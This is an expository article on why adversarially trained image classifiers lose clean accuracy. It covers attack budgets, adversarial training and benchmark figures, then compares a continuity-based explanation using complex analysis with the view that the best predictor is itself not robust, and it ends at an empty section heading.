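# Continuity constraints and the trade-off between robustness and accuracy in trained classifiers

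## The trade-off and the kinds of error that could cause it

Adversarial robustness is a trained classifier's ability to keep giving the right label despite small, deliberately chosen changes to its input. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that take a picture's pixel values and return one label from a fixed list. An ordinary image classifier can label a photograph correctly and then mislabel an altered copy that a person can't tell from the original. Since about 2018 researchers have known how to make networks much harder to fool, but these networks usually make more mistakes on unmodified pictures. This loss is the trade-off between robustness and accuracy, and researchers still disagree about its cause.

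### Perturbations and how to measure them

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, credit two groups with discovering adversarial examples. Biggio and co-workers showed that an attacker could evade support vector machines and neural networks by solving a minimisation problem over the input. Szegedy and co-workers independently found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and coined the name *adversarial example* for the altered input. Finding such inputs takes little computation, but random noise of the same size rarely produces one, so we can learn little about them from tests on noisy images.

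A picture can be written as a vector $x$ of pixel values, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a change to it as a vector $\delta$ whose size is measured by a norm. The $\ell_\infty$ norm of $\delta$ is the largest change to any single value, the $\ell_2$ norm is its Euclidean length, and the $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute changes. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 colour pictures in ten classes, the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget is 8/255, or eight steps on a screen's 256-level scale. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, it is 4/255. Budgets in different norms are hard to compare by eye. Shifting every value of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 gives a change of $\ell_2$ length 1.74, more than three times the usual $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5.

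Given a norm and a budget $\varepsilon$, the *robust accuracy* of a classifier is the share of test inputs that it labels correctly under every perturbation $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon$. *Clean accuracy* is the same share at $\varepsilon=0$. Nobody can try every perturbation, and a complete check is NP-complete for a common type of network. Researchers therefore search for a $\delta$ that causes an error, which is called an attack, and measure the share of inputs that are correctly labelled and on which the search fails. This share is an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better search might succeed on more inputs. Some methods can also prove for individual inputs that no perturbation within the budget changes the label. The share of inputs with both a correct label and a proof is the *certified accuracy*, which is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

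The usual method of searching for damaging inputs is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, is a public leaderboard built on it. The leaderboard accepts only networks with usable gradients, no randomness and no optimisation loop at prediction time, because defences that break these rules often make the search harder without removing those inputs.

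### Adversarial training

The standard defence puts the attack inside the training loop. Let $f_\theta$ be a network with adjustable weights $\theta$, let $(x_i,y_i)$ be the training pictures and their labels, and let $\ell$ be a loss, a number that grows as the network's output fits the label worse. Adversarial training aims at

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

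The inner maximum finds the worst permitted change to each picture, and the outer minimum adjusts the weights to keep the loss low under that change. Ordinary training is the case $\varepsilon=0$.

No formula solves the inner problem, so practitioners approximate it by projected gradient descent (PGD). For the $\ell_\infty$ norm, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, write the step as

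$$x^{(t+1)}=\Pi\big(x^{(t)}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x^{(t)}),y)\big).$$

Each step moves every pixel value by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and $\Pi$ then clips the result back into the budget and the valid pixel range. Their CIFAR recipe takes ten steps of 2/255. The search may miss the true maximum, so, as Brau and colleagues point out, the procedure minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss and gives no guarantee.

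Many recent recipes use a variant called TRADES, which adds to the clean loss a penalty, with weight $\beta$, on the difference between the network's outputs for the original and the altered picture. Changing $\beta$ shifts the balance between clean and robust accuracy, but not reliably. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues raised $\beta$ from 2 to 6 on CIFAR-10, and clean accuracy fell from 95.21% to 93.07%. Robust accuracy peaked at 71.31% for $\beta=3$ and ended at 70.69%, lower than where it began. Raising $\beta$ above 3 therefore reduced clean accuracy without improving robust accuracy.

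### How large the trade-off is

The size of the loss depends on which ordinary networks the robust ones are compared with. For each data set, the table gives two ordinary networks: the reference network in Croce and colleagues' leaderboard, and the most accurate one that Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, found among published results. It also gives the leaderboard's top robust network and, because the newest leaderboard entry dates from 2024, a stronger one from outside it. For CIFAR-10, the outside network is a vision transformer (ViT), a network built on attention layers, which Wu and colleagues trained on real and synthetic pictures. For ImageNet, it is a transformer with a billion weights that Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained on more than a billion captioned pictures from the web. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial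 Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, still chose it and its smaller counterpart to represent large-scale robust vision models.

| Data set and $\ell_\infty$ budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary, reference (WideResNet-28-10) | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| | Ordinary, best published | 99.50% | not given |
| | Robust, top of leaderboard (WideResNet-94-16) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
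| | Robust, ViT-L/2 | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Ordinary, reference (ResNet-50) | 76.52% | 0.00% |
| | Ordinary, best published | 91.00% | not given |
| | Robust, top of leaderboard (Swin-L) | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| | Robust, ViT-g/14 | 83.9% | 71.0% |

The strongest robust networks are less accurate than the best ordinary networks by 3.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.1 points on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 gap is the larger one when measured by the ratio of error rates, since the robust network misclassifies 4.2% of pictures and the ordinary one 0.5%, a more than eightfold difference. The gap looks trivial, or even reversed, when the robust networks are compared with the reference networks, but the robust networks have an advantage in that comparison because they are far larger and in some cases were trained on far more data.

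Bunzel made the comparison for all 186 robust networks on the leaderboard. On average, they are less accurate than the best ordinary network by 12.0 points on CIFAR-10, 17.9 on ImageNet and 29.5 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten. Pairing each robust network with an ordinary one of the same or a similar architecture reduces these gaps to 7.6, 8.5 and 17.5 points, and only two robust networks are more accurate than their counterparts, each by about 0.4 points. The paired figures are the closest estimate of the accuracy lost to adversarial training itself, but they are rough. About half of the pairs match similar, not identical, architectures, the ordinary accuracies come from other people's papers and code, and roughly a quarter of the robust CIFAR networks had extra training data.

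Differences of a point or two mean little. One network has 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack in Bunzel's account and 73.10% in Croce and colleagues' table, presumably because the table uses the best attack anyone has found. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports new measurements of leaderboard networks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, and eleven of the networks score between 0.6 and 2.2 points higher in clean accuracy than on the leaderboard. But sampling cannot explain gaps of seven points. The best networks also fall short in robust accuracy as well as clean accuracy, since under attack they still fail on a quarter of CIFAR-10 pictures and 29% of ImageNet ones. An explanation of the trade-off has to account for both shortfalls.

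### Scores, labels and slopes

One proposed cause of the trade-off is continuity. With two classes, a network computes a real number $f(x)$, the *score*, and its sign gives the label. With more classes, the network computes one score per class and assigns the class with the largest score. Three properties of a score matter in what follows.

- The score is *continuous* if, at every $x$, $f(x')\to f(x)$ as $x'\to x$.
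- It is *Lipschitz* if $|f(x)-f(x')|\le L\,\|x-x'\|$ for all $x$ and $x'$. The smallest such $L$ is its Lipschitz constant, or slope limit.
- It is *locally Lipschitz* within distance $r$ of the data if $|f(x')-f(x'')|\le L\,\|x'-x''\|$ whenever $x'$ and $x''$ both lie within $r$ of the same data point.

The function $\mathrm{sign}(x)\sqrt{|x|}$ is continuous on the whole real line but not Lipschitz, because its slope grows without limit near zero. If every data point lies at least 0.5 from zero, however, the slope within 0.25 of the data never exceeds 1, so the function is locally Lipschitz around the data.

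Unlike the score, the label cannot change gradually. If we blend a cat picture gradually into a dog picture, the label must switch somewhere along the way, and pictures arbitrarily close together at that point have different labels. Every classifier that uses more than one label on a connected domain therefore jumps at its boundary, however smooth its score. (On a domain made of separate pieces, the label can avoid the jump by staying constant on each piece.) Brau and colleagues conclude that since no non-constant classifier is Lipschitz in the strict sense, "a Lipschitz classifier" must mean one with a Lipschitz score. Similarly, "a continuous classifier" must mean one with a continuous score. In this sense, nearly all trained networks are continuous, and those built from standard layers other than attention layers are also Lipschitz. Their Lipschitz constants are unknown, and the easy estimate,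 the product of the layers' own constants, is usually far too high.

Slope matters because it ties the two kinds of risk together. Write $R(f)$ for the *clean risk*, the expected loss on unmodified inputs, and $R_\varepsilon(f)$ for the *robust risk*, the expected worst loss within the budget. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Nonasymptotic Bounds for Adversarial Excess Risk under Misspecified Models*, prove that

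$$R(f)\;\le\;R_\varepsilon(f)\;\le\;R(f)+\mathrm{Lip}(\ell)\,\mathrm{Lip}(f)\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\mathrm{Lip}(\ell)$ limits how fast the loss can change with the score. For a score of slope 1, a loss of slope 1 and a budget of 8/255, an attacker can add at most 0.03 to the expected loss.

A slope limit alone does not restrict which labels a Lipschitz score can assign, because dividing the score by a large enough constant brings its slope below any positive limit without changing a label. But the division can change the loss. The hinge loss, $\max(0,\,1-y f(x))$ with $y=\pm1$, is zero only when the score is at least 1 on the correct side, a requirement called a *margin*. For the loss to be zero on two pictures with opposite labels, their scores must therefore be at least 2 apart. Since pixel values run from 0 to 1, no two pictures are more than 1 apart in $\ell_\infty$ distance, so a score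 with slope at most 1 cannot bring the loss to zero on any such pair. Continuity, a bounded slope, and a bounded slope combined with a large-margin requirement are thus three different constraints, and evidence that one of them hurts accuracy is not evidence that the others do.

### Three kinds of error, and a conflict of aims

Learning theory offers a way to sort the possible causes. A learning method picks its answer from a *hypothesis class* $H$, such as all networks of a given architecture. Let $\hat f$ be the network that training actually delivers, $f_n$ the member of $H$ with the lowest average robust loss on the $n$ training examples, $f_H$ the member with the lowest robust risk, and $f^*$ the best function of any kind. Then

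$$R_\varepsilon(\hat f)-R_\varepsilon(f^*)=\underbrace{R_\varepsilon(\hat f)-R_\varepsilon(f_n)}_{\text{optimisation}}+\underbrace{R_\varepsilon(f_n)-R_\varepsilon(f_H)}_{\text{estimation}}+\underbrace{R_\varepsilon(f_H)-R_\varepsilon(f^*)}_{\text{approximation}}.$$

Optimisation error is evident when a different optimiser does better with the same network and data. In an extreme case from Wu and colleagues, their smaller transformer reached 75.06% clean accuracy with stochastic gradient descent and 94.35% with Lion, a newer optimiser. The same change raised a WideResNet's accuracy only from 92.44% to 92.47%, so the choice between these two optimisers is not what limits the WideResNet.

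Estimation error appears as a gap between training and test results, and it shrinks with more examples. Huang and colleagues describe a symptom called robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images declines while training loss keeps falling and clean accuracy holds steady. When Wu and colleagues trained their smaller transformer on CIFAR-10 alone, it reached 77.16% clean accuracy and 56.85% accuracy under a PGD attack. With synthetic images as nine tenths of the training mixture, it reached 94.40% and 73.77%. Both accuracies rose, which suggests that much of the apparent trade-off on a small data set comes from a shortage of examples.

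Approximation error is the error that remains when data are plentiful and optimisation has succeeded. A richer hypothesis class reduces it, but more data does not. In practice, the effects of capacity and data are hard to separate. Wang and colleagues found that moving to a larger transformer raised accuracy under a PGD attack by 0.2 points when they trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million images, and by 2.2 points when they trained on a dataset ten times larger. If continuity were the obstacle, accuracy should level off however far network size, data and training time grow, because a larger network is as continuous as a small one. Only a model with a discontinuous score should get past that plateau.

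Theorists have not yet established how much of the loss comes from each kind of error. Liu and colleagues bound the excess robust risk by a generalisation term plus an approximation term. With suitably sized networks, the part of the bound that does not depend on the attack shrinks, up to logarithmic factors, like $n^{-\alpha/(2d+3\alpha)}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, $d$ the number of input values and $\alpha$ the smoothness of the target. For CIFAR-10, $d$ is 3,072. With $\alpha=1$ and fifty million examples, the factor is 0.997, so this part of the bound shrinks by almost nothing, and real networks plainly do better than that. Liu and colleagues also measure excess risk against the best *smooth* function, not the best function of any kind, so their approximation term would leave out any loss caused by continuity itself.

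The lost clean accuracy may also have a source outside the decomposition. Adversarial training aims for low robust risk, and the function $f^*$ that minimizes it need not be the *Bayes classifier*, which has the lowest possible clean error. If pictures of two classes were so similar that an attacker could turn one into the other within the budget, the Bayes classifier would still tell them apart on clean inputs. $f^*$ would have to give both the same label and so misclassify one, and neither more data nor a better network would recover that loss.

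Researchers disagree about which kind of error causes robust networks to lose clean accuracy. In *On Continuity of Robust and Accurate Classifiers*, Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati (2023) attribute the loss to approximation error that no continuous score can avoid, and they call the size of this error the continuity bias. Others attribute it to the data, arguing that the most accurate predictor relies on features an attacker can alter, so robustness reduces the accuracy of any function, whether or not it is continuous. A third group blames current training methods, because the classes in standard data sets are far enough apart for a continuous, even locally Lipschitz, score to be both robust and accurate. A fourth group cites a scaling law for adversarial training to argue that networks are still too small and training sets too poor.

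## The view that continuity is the obstacle

Barati and colleagues accept that a robust and accurate classifier can exist, but argue that it may need a separate continuous score for each region of the input space, and that these scores may not join into one continuous score. Each score can be accurate in its own region, and the error comes from joining them into a single continuous one. They recommend training different continuous classifiers for different regions and switching between them, which makes the combined score discontinuous.

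### The continuity bias

Let $t$ be the target that a learning method tries to match, $\mathcal X$ the input space, $C(\mathcal X)$ the set of continuous functions on it, and $\mathrm{loss}(x,h;t)$ the loss of a score $h$ at the input $x$. Barati and colleagues define the continuity bias of a discontinuous target as

$$B=\inf_{h\in C(\mathcal X)}\;\sup_{x\in\mathcal X}\;\mathrm{loss}(x,h;t).$$

The supremum is the worst-case loss of $h$ over all inputs, and the infimum is the smallest worst-case loss that continuous functions can reach or approach. If $B=0$, continuous functions can match the target as closely as we like at every input at once. If $B>0$, every continuous function has inputs on which its loss is at least $B$ or arbitrarily close to it.

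Suppose a target on the real line equals $-1$ to the left of zero and $+1$ from zero onwards, and the loss is $|h(x)-t(x)|$. A continuous $h$ has nearly the same value just to the left of zero as at zero, so it must miss one of the two target values by about 1 or more. The constant function 0 misses both by exactly 1, so $B=1$. The average loss can be much smaller. A score that stays at $-1$ up to $-w$, rises linearly to $+1$ at $w$ and stays there is wrong only on an interval of width $2w$, which we can make as narrow as we like. The continuity bias is therefore a worst-case quantity, unlike the usual approximation error, which is an expected loss.

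In classification, the target is the Bayes classifier, which is a step function when the classes are separable. This jump alone does not prove that continuity is the obstacle, since even a smooth score gives labels that jump. Barati and colleagues ask whether the jumps can be smoothed out without spoiling the classifier.

### Covering the input space with local classifiers

They put the question in the language of PAC learning, short for *probably approximately correct*. A score $h$ is PAC for a random input $X$ if

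$$\mathbb P\big[\mathrm{loss}(X,h)\le\tau\big]\ge 1-\eta$$

for some tolerance $\tau$ and failure probability $\eta$, both between 0 and 1. It is PAC on a region if this holds for every random input with values in that region. That is a stronger demand than it looks. One permitted choice of $X$ takes a single value $x$ with certainty, and then the probability is either 0 or 1, so the loss at $x$ must be at most $\tau$. A score that is PAC on a region therefore has a small loss at every point of it, whether the point is a natural picture or one that an attacker has altered.

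A *PAC covering* of a region $\Omega$ is a collection of overlapping open patches $\Omega_k$ that together contain $\Omega$, each with a continuous score $h_k$ that is PAC on its patch. Two neighbouring scores can give the same label on their overlap but have different values. For example, one might give a cat picture 0.8 and the other 3. To get a single score on all of $\Omega$, we have to correct the local scores so that they agree wherever patches overlap. Barati and colleagues consider correcting them by subtraction and by division. In both cases, they require neighbouring scores to be zero at the same points of their overlap, so that both put the decision boundary in the same place.

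The *first smoothing problem*, or difference problem, asks for continuous functions $g_k$ on the patches such that

$$h_k-h_l=g_k-g_l\quad\text{on }\Omega_k\cap\Omega_l.$$

Rearranging gives $h_k-g_k=h_l-g_l$, so the corrected scores agree on every overlap and together define one continuous score, $h=h_k-g_k$. But subtracting $g_k$ can move the decision boundary from where $h_k=0$ to where $h_k=g_k$.

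The *second smoothing problem*, or ratio problem, asks for continuous functions $g_k$ that are never zero and satisfy

$$\frac{h_k}{h_l}=\frac{g_k}{g_l}\quad\text{on }\Omega_k\cap\Omega_l.$$

The joined score is then $h=h_k/g_k$. Since $g_k$ is never zero, dividing by it neither creates nor removes zeros, so the local classifiers' decision boundary doesn't change.

Barati and colleagues call a smoothing problem *feasible* if corrections exist that satisfy the overlap equation, and *optimal* if the joined score is also PAC on all of $\Omega$. The ideal corrections, $g_k=0$ for differences and $g_k=1$ for ratios, leave the local scores unchanged, but they are feasible only if those scores already agree. Otherwise, we can look for feasible corrections as close to the ideal ones as possible. Barati and colleagues note that the joined score is not guaranteed to be PAC in general.

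### From a gradient penalty to complex numbers

The tools for deciding feasibility come from complex analysis, and the route to them starts from an ordinary training method. Many defences add a penalty on the gradient of the score with respect to the input. Close to any given picture the score is roughly linear, and the penalty pushes that linear approximation towards being flat, so that small changes to the picture have little effect. As a model of all such methods, Barati and colleagues minimise

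$$\mathcal L(h)=\tfrac12\int_{\mathcal X}\|\nabla h(x)\|^2\,dx+\int_{\mathcal X}s(x)\,\mathrm{loss}(x,h;t)\,dx,$$

where $s$ is the probability density of the training inputs. The integral of $\|\nabla h\|^2$ is called the *Dirichlet energy*. Since the cube of possible pixel values has volume 1, the energy there is simply the mean squared slope. Keeping it low does not impose a slope limit in the Lipschitz sense, because a function with a low mean slope can still rise very steeply in a small region.

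The minimum is taken over functions, not over the weights of a particular network. At the minimum, adding a small multiple of any smooth function $v$ to $h$ must leave $\mathcal L$ unchanged to first order. If $v$ is zero at the edge of the domain, integration by parts turns the change in the energy term into $-\int v\,\Delta h$, where the Laplacian $\Delta h$ is the sum of the second derivatives of $h$ in each input direction. The change in the loss term is $\int v\,s\,\mathrm{loss}_h$, where $\mathrm{loss}_h$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the score. The two can cancel for every $v$ only if

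$$\Delta h(x)=s(x)\,\mathrm{loss}_h(x,h;t).$$

We use this partial differential equation because it describes the trained score without assuming any architecture. Where there are no training data, or where the loss has already reached its minimum, the right-hand side is zero and the score is *harmonic*, meaning that its value at each point is the average of its values on any small sphere centered there. In one dimension, harmonic functions are straight lines, so the score is linear between neighboring training points. In higher dimensions, the score resembles a stretched membrane that only the data pull out of shape.

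Barati and colleagues simplify the model in two ways. They replace the right-hand side, which depends on $h$, with an unknown function independent of $h$. They also weight all parts of the input space equally in the energy. They consider a weighted version more realistic, but the weights would complicate the analysis.

If the pixel cube is rescaled to have sides of length $\pi$, the solutions are sums of products of cosines, $\cos(\alpha_1x_1)\cdots\cos(\alpha_dx_d)$, with whole numbers $\alpha_j$. The energy of each product is proportional to $\alpha_1^2+\dots+\alpha_d^2$, so the penalty suppresses rapid oscillations most strongly. These cosines are also defined for complex inputs, and Barati and colleagues replace each pixel value $x_j$ with a complex number $z_j=x_j+iy_j$. They do this because a harmonic function minimises the energy for given values on the *boundary* of a region, whereas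 training pictures lie anywhere inside the pixel cube. Adding an imaginary dimension for each real one lets them treat the real pictures as lying on the boundary of a larger, complex region.

The extended functions are *holomorphic*, meaning that they have a complex derivative at every point. That is, $\big(h(z+w)-h(z)\big)/w$ tends to the same limit from whatever direction the complex number $w$ approaches zero. With several variables, this holds in each of them. Near every point, a holomorphic function equals its power series, and its values on one small ball determine it throughout a connected region containing the ball. We therefore cannot change a holomorphic score only locally, as we can a continuous one.

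A *domain of holomorphy* is a region on which at least one holomorphic function exists that cannot be extended across any part of the boundary. Every open region qualifies when there is one complex variable, but some fail when there are two or more. For example, if we cut a small closed ball out of the middle of a larger ball, every holomorphic function on what remains extends across the hole. Convex regions qualify, including the set of complex points whose real parts lie inside the pixel cube.

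### Theorem III.1 and the Cousin problems

The central result of Barati and colleagues, their Theorem III.1, concerns a domain of holomorphy with a covering by finitely many patches, where every local score is holomorphic and neighbouring scores have the same zeros on their overlap. It has two parts:

1. The difference problem is always feasible, and it has holomorphic solutions.
2. The ratio problem is feasible with continuous corrections if and only if it is feasible with holomorphic ones.

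The proof turns the smoothing problems into the two Cousin problems, which Pierre Cousin introduced in 1895. The task in both is to determine whether functions given patch by patch can come from a single function on the whole region.

For the difference problem, let $d_{kl}=h_l-h_k$ on each overlap. These differences satisfy $d_{kl}+d_{lk}=0$ and, where three patches meet, $d_{jk}+d_{kl}+d_{lj}=0$. They are therefore valid data for the first Cousin problem, which always has a continuous solution. One solution uses continuous weights $\rho_j\ge0$ that add up to 1 at every point, with each $\rho_j$ equal to zero outside its own patch. The corrections $g_k=\sum_j\rho_j(h_k-h_j)$ have the required differences, and the joined score $h_k-g_k$ equals $\sum_j\rho_jh_j$, a weighted average of the local scores. Whether this average still has a low loss depends on the loss function and does not follow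 from the theorem.

Blending cannot produce a holomorphic solution, because a holomorphic weight that is zero on a small ball is zero everywhere. Barati and colleagues therefore rely on the classical theorem that every first Cousin problem on a domain of holomorphy is solvable. Cartan and Oka had proved it by the mid-1930s, according to *Karl Stein (1913-2000)* (2010).

The ratio problem has the same structure, with multiplication in place of addition. The ratios $q_{kl}=h_l/h_k$ satisfy $q_{kl}q_{lk}=1$ and $q_{jk}q_{kl}q_{lj}=1$. They are never zero as long as neighbouring scores vanish to the same order, so that their zeros cancel. These are the data of the second Cousin problem, which *Karl Stein (1913-2000)* states geometrically. Given a surface that is, in each small neighbourhood, the zero set of some holomorphic function, the problem is to find one function on the whole domain with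 the same zeros. In classification, the surface is the decision boundary.

Part 2 of the theorem rests on Oka's 1939 result that a second Cousin problem on a domain of holomorphy has a holomorphic solution if it has a continuous one (*Survey of Oka theory*, 2010). The idea is to take logarithms, which turn ratios into differences, as in *A Weak Coherence Theorem and Remarks to the Oka Theory* (2017). Suppose we have continuous corrections $g_k$ that are never zero, on patches without holes. Each $g_k$ then has a continuous logarithm. On an overlap, $\log g_k-\log g_l$ is a logarithm of the holomorphic function $h_k/h_l$, so it is holomorphic too. Solving the first Cousin problem then gives holomorphic functions $c_k$ with $c_k-c_l=\log g_k-\log g_l$. The functions $e^{c_k}$ are holomorphic and never zero, and their ratios are $e^{c_k}/e^{c_l}=h_k/h_l$.

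This argument requires a continuous solution to start from, and there may be none. The logarithm of a complex number is fixed only up to multiples of $2\pi i$. Where three patches meet, the three ratios multiply to 1, but their logarithms may add up to a nonzero multiple of $2\pi i$, and sometimes no choice of logarithms removes the mismatch everywhere. The obstruction is topological, as in a Möbius strip, a band of paper whose ends are joined after a half twist. We can choose one side to call the top on any short stretch, but we cannot keep to that choice all the way round. *Hans Grauert (1930-2011)* (2013) likewise notes that, in the second Cousin problem, even continuous functions with the required property might not exist.

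The case against continuity is that corrections by subtraction always exist but can move the decision boundary, while corrections by division keep the boundary in place but may not exist. So even if every patch has an accurate classifier, there may be no accurate continuous classifier on the whole.

Barati and colleagues use a second theorem to get from joining scores to the existence of classifiers. They argue that, on a compact convex set of real inputs, a continuous PAC classifier for two classes exists if and only if some holomorphic function on a surrounding complex region has the classifier's decision boundary as its zero set. If a continuous classifier $h_c$ exists, the ratios $h_k/h_c$ are a continuous solution to the ratio problem, and Theorem III.1 then gives a holomorphic solution with the same zeros. They infer that no continuous PAC classifier can have a decision boundary that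 is not the zero set of a holomorphic function. This inference is open to objection because a continuous score can be zero along a line with a sharp corner, which no holomorphic function has as its exact zero set.

### Adversarial examples as a failure of uniform convergence

The same view offers an explanation for why adversarial examples exist. Training with increasingly rich hypothesis classes and increasingly large training sets produces a sequence of scores $h_1,h_2,\dots$. The sequence converges *pointwise* to a target if, at each input, the error eventually stays below any given tolerance, though this may take much longer at some inputs than at others. It converges *uniformly* if, for any given tolerance, there is a stage after which the error is below that tolerance at every input. A uniform limit of continuous functions is continuous, so continuous scores cannot converge uniformly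 to a discontinuous target.

In the step function example, as the climb from $-1$ to $+1$ gets steeper, the interval of error shrinks towards nothing, but the largest error inside it stays at 1. Errors therefore become rarer in a test on random inputs, but an attacker who searches for the largest error nearby still finds one.

Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati (2021), in *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks*, first worked out this idea on a problem with two training points, $x=0$ with a negative label and $x=1$ with a positive one. They compared two polynomial classifiers, both with the largest possible margin but built from different sets of basic polynomials. Bernstein polynomials of degree $m$ give the score

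$$f_m(x)=x^m-(1-x)^m,$$

which changes sign only at the midpoint and so has no adversarial examples. Chebyshev polynomials, defined by $T_i(\cos\theta)=\cos i\theta$, give a score that oscillates. At degree 3 it is $2u^3-u$ with $u=2x-1$. This score is correct at both training points, but it is negative for every $x$ between 0.5 and about 0.85, where the nearest training point is positive. An input at 0.9 has the right label and loses it after a shift of 0.05. Higher degrees make matters worse. At degree 29, the nearest wrong region begins less than 0.003 from the training point.

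*An Analytic Framework for Robust Training of Artificial Neural Networks* (Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati, 2022) attributes the difference to uniform convergence, which Bernstein polynomials guarantee when they approximate a continuous function and Chebyshev series do not. But the example does not quite support that explanation. The paper uses $x^m$ on the interval from 0 to 1 to illustrate a sequence that converges to zero, but not uniformly, and the Bernstein score is made of such terms. The score tends to 0 at every point strictly between the two training points, but not uniformly, and it still gives every point the right label, so a score can be perfectly robust without converging uniformly. The Chebyshev classifier is fragile because its error repeatedly changes the sign of the score.

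The 2021 paper also offers an explanation of why adversarial training works. Barati and colleagues fixed the degree of the Chebyshev classifier at 30, added more training points and labelled each by the nearer of the two original points. With evenly spaced points, the classifier did not converge even when there were many more than 30. With points crowded towards the two ends of the interval, in a Chebyshev grid, it converged once there were about as many as expected. The hypothesis class was the same in both cases, so the difference came from where the points were placed. On this reading, adversarial training helps because the attack finds inputs near the peaks of the error and adds them to the training set. This reduces estimation error, whereas the later claim that continuity leaves an error no training set can remove is considerably stronger.

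The 2021 paper concedes that the polynomials could not explain *transfer*, in which an adversarial example made for one network often fools another with a different architecture. Barati and colleagues prove in the 2022 paper that, with enough training data, consistent learning methods that pick a square-integrable holomorphic function end up close to the same limit in both values and gradients. Since attacks follow the gradient, an attack on one such classifier should work on another. Square-integrable functions in general do not cluster in this way, which is one reason to prefer the holomorphic model.

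The holomorphic model also limits where convergence can fail. Krantz (2010), in *On Limits of Sequences of Holomorphic Functions*, proves that if a sequence of holomorphic functions converges pointwise on a region, the limit is holomorphic on a dense open subset, one that intersects every ball in the region. The convergence is uniform on compact parts of that subset. The limit can still be discontinuous elsewhere, and Krantz constructs holomorphic functions on a square in the complex plane that tend to 1 on the two axes and to 0 at all other points. Barati and colleagues use the theorem to picture a sequence of classifiers that converges well on most patches of the input space and badly along the boundaries between them.

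It is uncertain how far this picture applies to real networks. Krantz notes that no such theorem holds for real-variable functions that have power series, since polynomials can uniformly approximate any continuous function, even one with corners everywhere. The result therefore applies to a network only if its scores extend to complex inputs and also converge there, and the scores of ordinary networks need not do either.

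### Answers to rival explanations

Tsipras and colleagues constructed two-class problems in which accuracy and robustness conflict, and they concluded that the same conflict causes the trade-off in practice. Barati and colleagues reply that this explanation makes a classifier with both properties impossible in principle. Their own explanation places no restriction on the best classifier and treats the trade-off as approximation error, which would vanish without the continuity constraint. The two views lead to different predictions about a model that switches between local classifiers. Switching should recover the lost accuracy if continuity is the obstacle, but it cannot help if the conflict lies in the data, as Tsipras and colleagues hold.

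Ilyas and colleagues blame features that predict the label well but that an attacker can easily alter. Barati and colleagues give a similar explanation, suggesting that useful features are defined only locally, each in its own part of the input space. A classifier relies on these local features because no alternative works as well on natural inputs.

The work of Yang and colleagues supports one half of the continuity view and challenges the other. They found that some standard training sets are separable, which Barati and colleagues cite as evidence against an unavoidable conflict between accuracy and robustness. But Yang and colleagues also use separation to prove, according to a NeurIPS reviewer's summary, that a classifier exists which withstands every attack up to a certain size. Barati and colleagues object that the common belief that a continuous score can be both robust and accurate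 is a strong assumption, and they consider it false in common applications.

This argument also applies to TRADES. Changing its penalty weight $\beta$ only changes which continuous score the training favours, so if every continuous score has a positive continuity bias, no value of $\beta$ can remove that bias.

Barati and colleagues present all this as a proposal, supported by experiments on small greyscale pictures of digits and clothing. They concede that the effect of continuity is hard to separate from that of their design choices, and that whether the best robust classifier can be continuous will remain an open question until there is a suitable proof.

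## The view that the best predictor is itself not robust

Barati and colleagues accept that a classifier can be both robust and accurate. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argue that for some data no such classifier exists, so neither unlimited training data nor discontinuous functions would recover the lost accuracy.

### A boundary that robustness moves

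Suppose each input is a number between 0 and 1, and its true label is "left" if it is below 0.5 and "right" otherwise. The inputs have density 1.6 on the left half and 0.4 on the right half, so four fifths of them lie on the left. An attacker can move an input by up to 0.05.

A classifier that switches from "left" to "right" at 0.5 has no clean error. But the attacker can push every input between 0.45 and 0.55 across the threshold, and these inputs make up $1.6\times0.05+0.4\times0.05=0.10$ of the data, so the robust error is 10%. If we move the threshold to 0.55, the classifier mislabels the inputs between 0.5 and 0.55, which gives a clean error of $0.4\times0.05$, or 2%. But the attacker can no longer push inputs below 0.5 across the threshold, so the only robust errors are on inputs between 0.5 and 0.6, which make up 4% of the data. Each 0.01 that we move the threshold from 0.5 towards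 0.55 adds 0.4 percentage points to the clean error and takes 1.2 off the robust error.

No classifier has a robust error below 4%. Each input $0.5+s$ on the right, for $s$ between 0 and 0.1, can be paired with the input $0.4+s$ on the left. The two are 0.1 apart, so the attacker can move either of them to the midpoint, where the classifier's single answer is wrong for one of them. The classifier must therefore fail on at least one member of every pair. Its robust error is lowest if it fails only on the rarer inputs on the right, which gives $0.4\times0.1$, or 4%. A classifier with no clean error has to switch at 0.5, and its robust error is 10%, so no classifier achieves both the lowest clean error and the lowest robust error. Continuity does not cause this trade-off, since the scores for the two classifiers, $x-0.5$ and $x-0.55$, are both continuous with slope 1.

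The conflict disappears if the density is 1 on both halves. The pairing argument then gives a minimum robust error of 10%, and the threshold at 0.5 achieves it with no clean error. Every other threshold between 0.45 and 0.55 also achieves it, but with some clean error. The attacker succeeds as often against the threshold at 0.5 as before, but now no other classifier has a lower robust error.

### Uneven classes and uneven features

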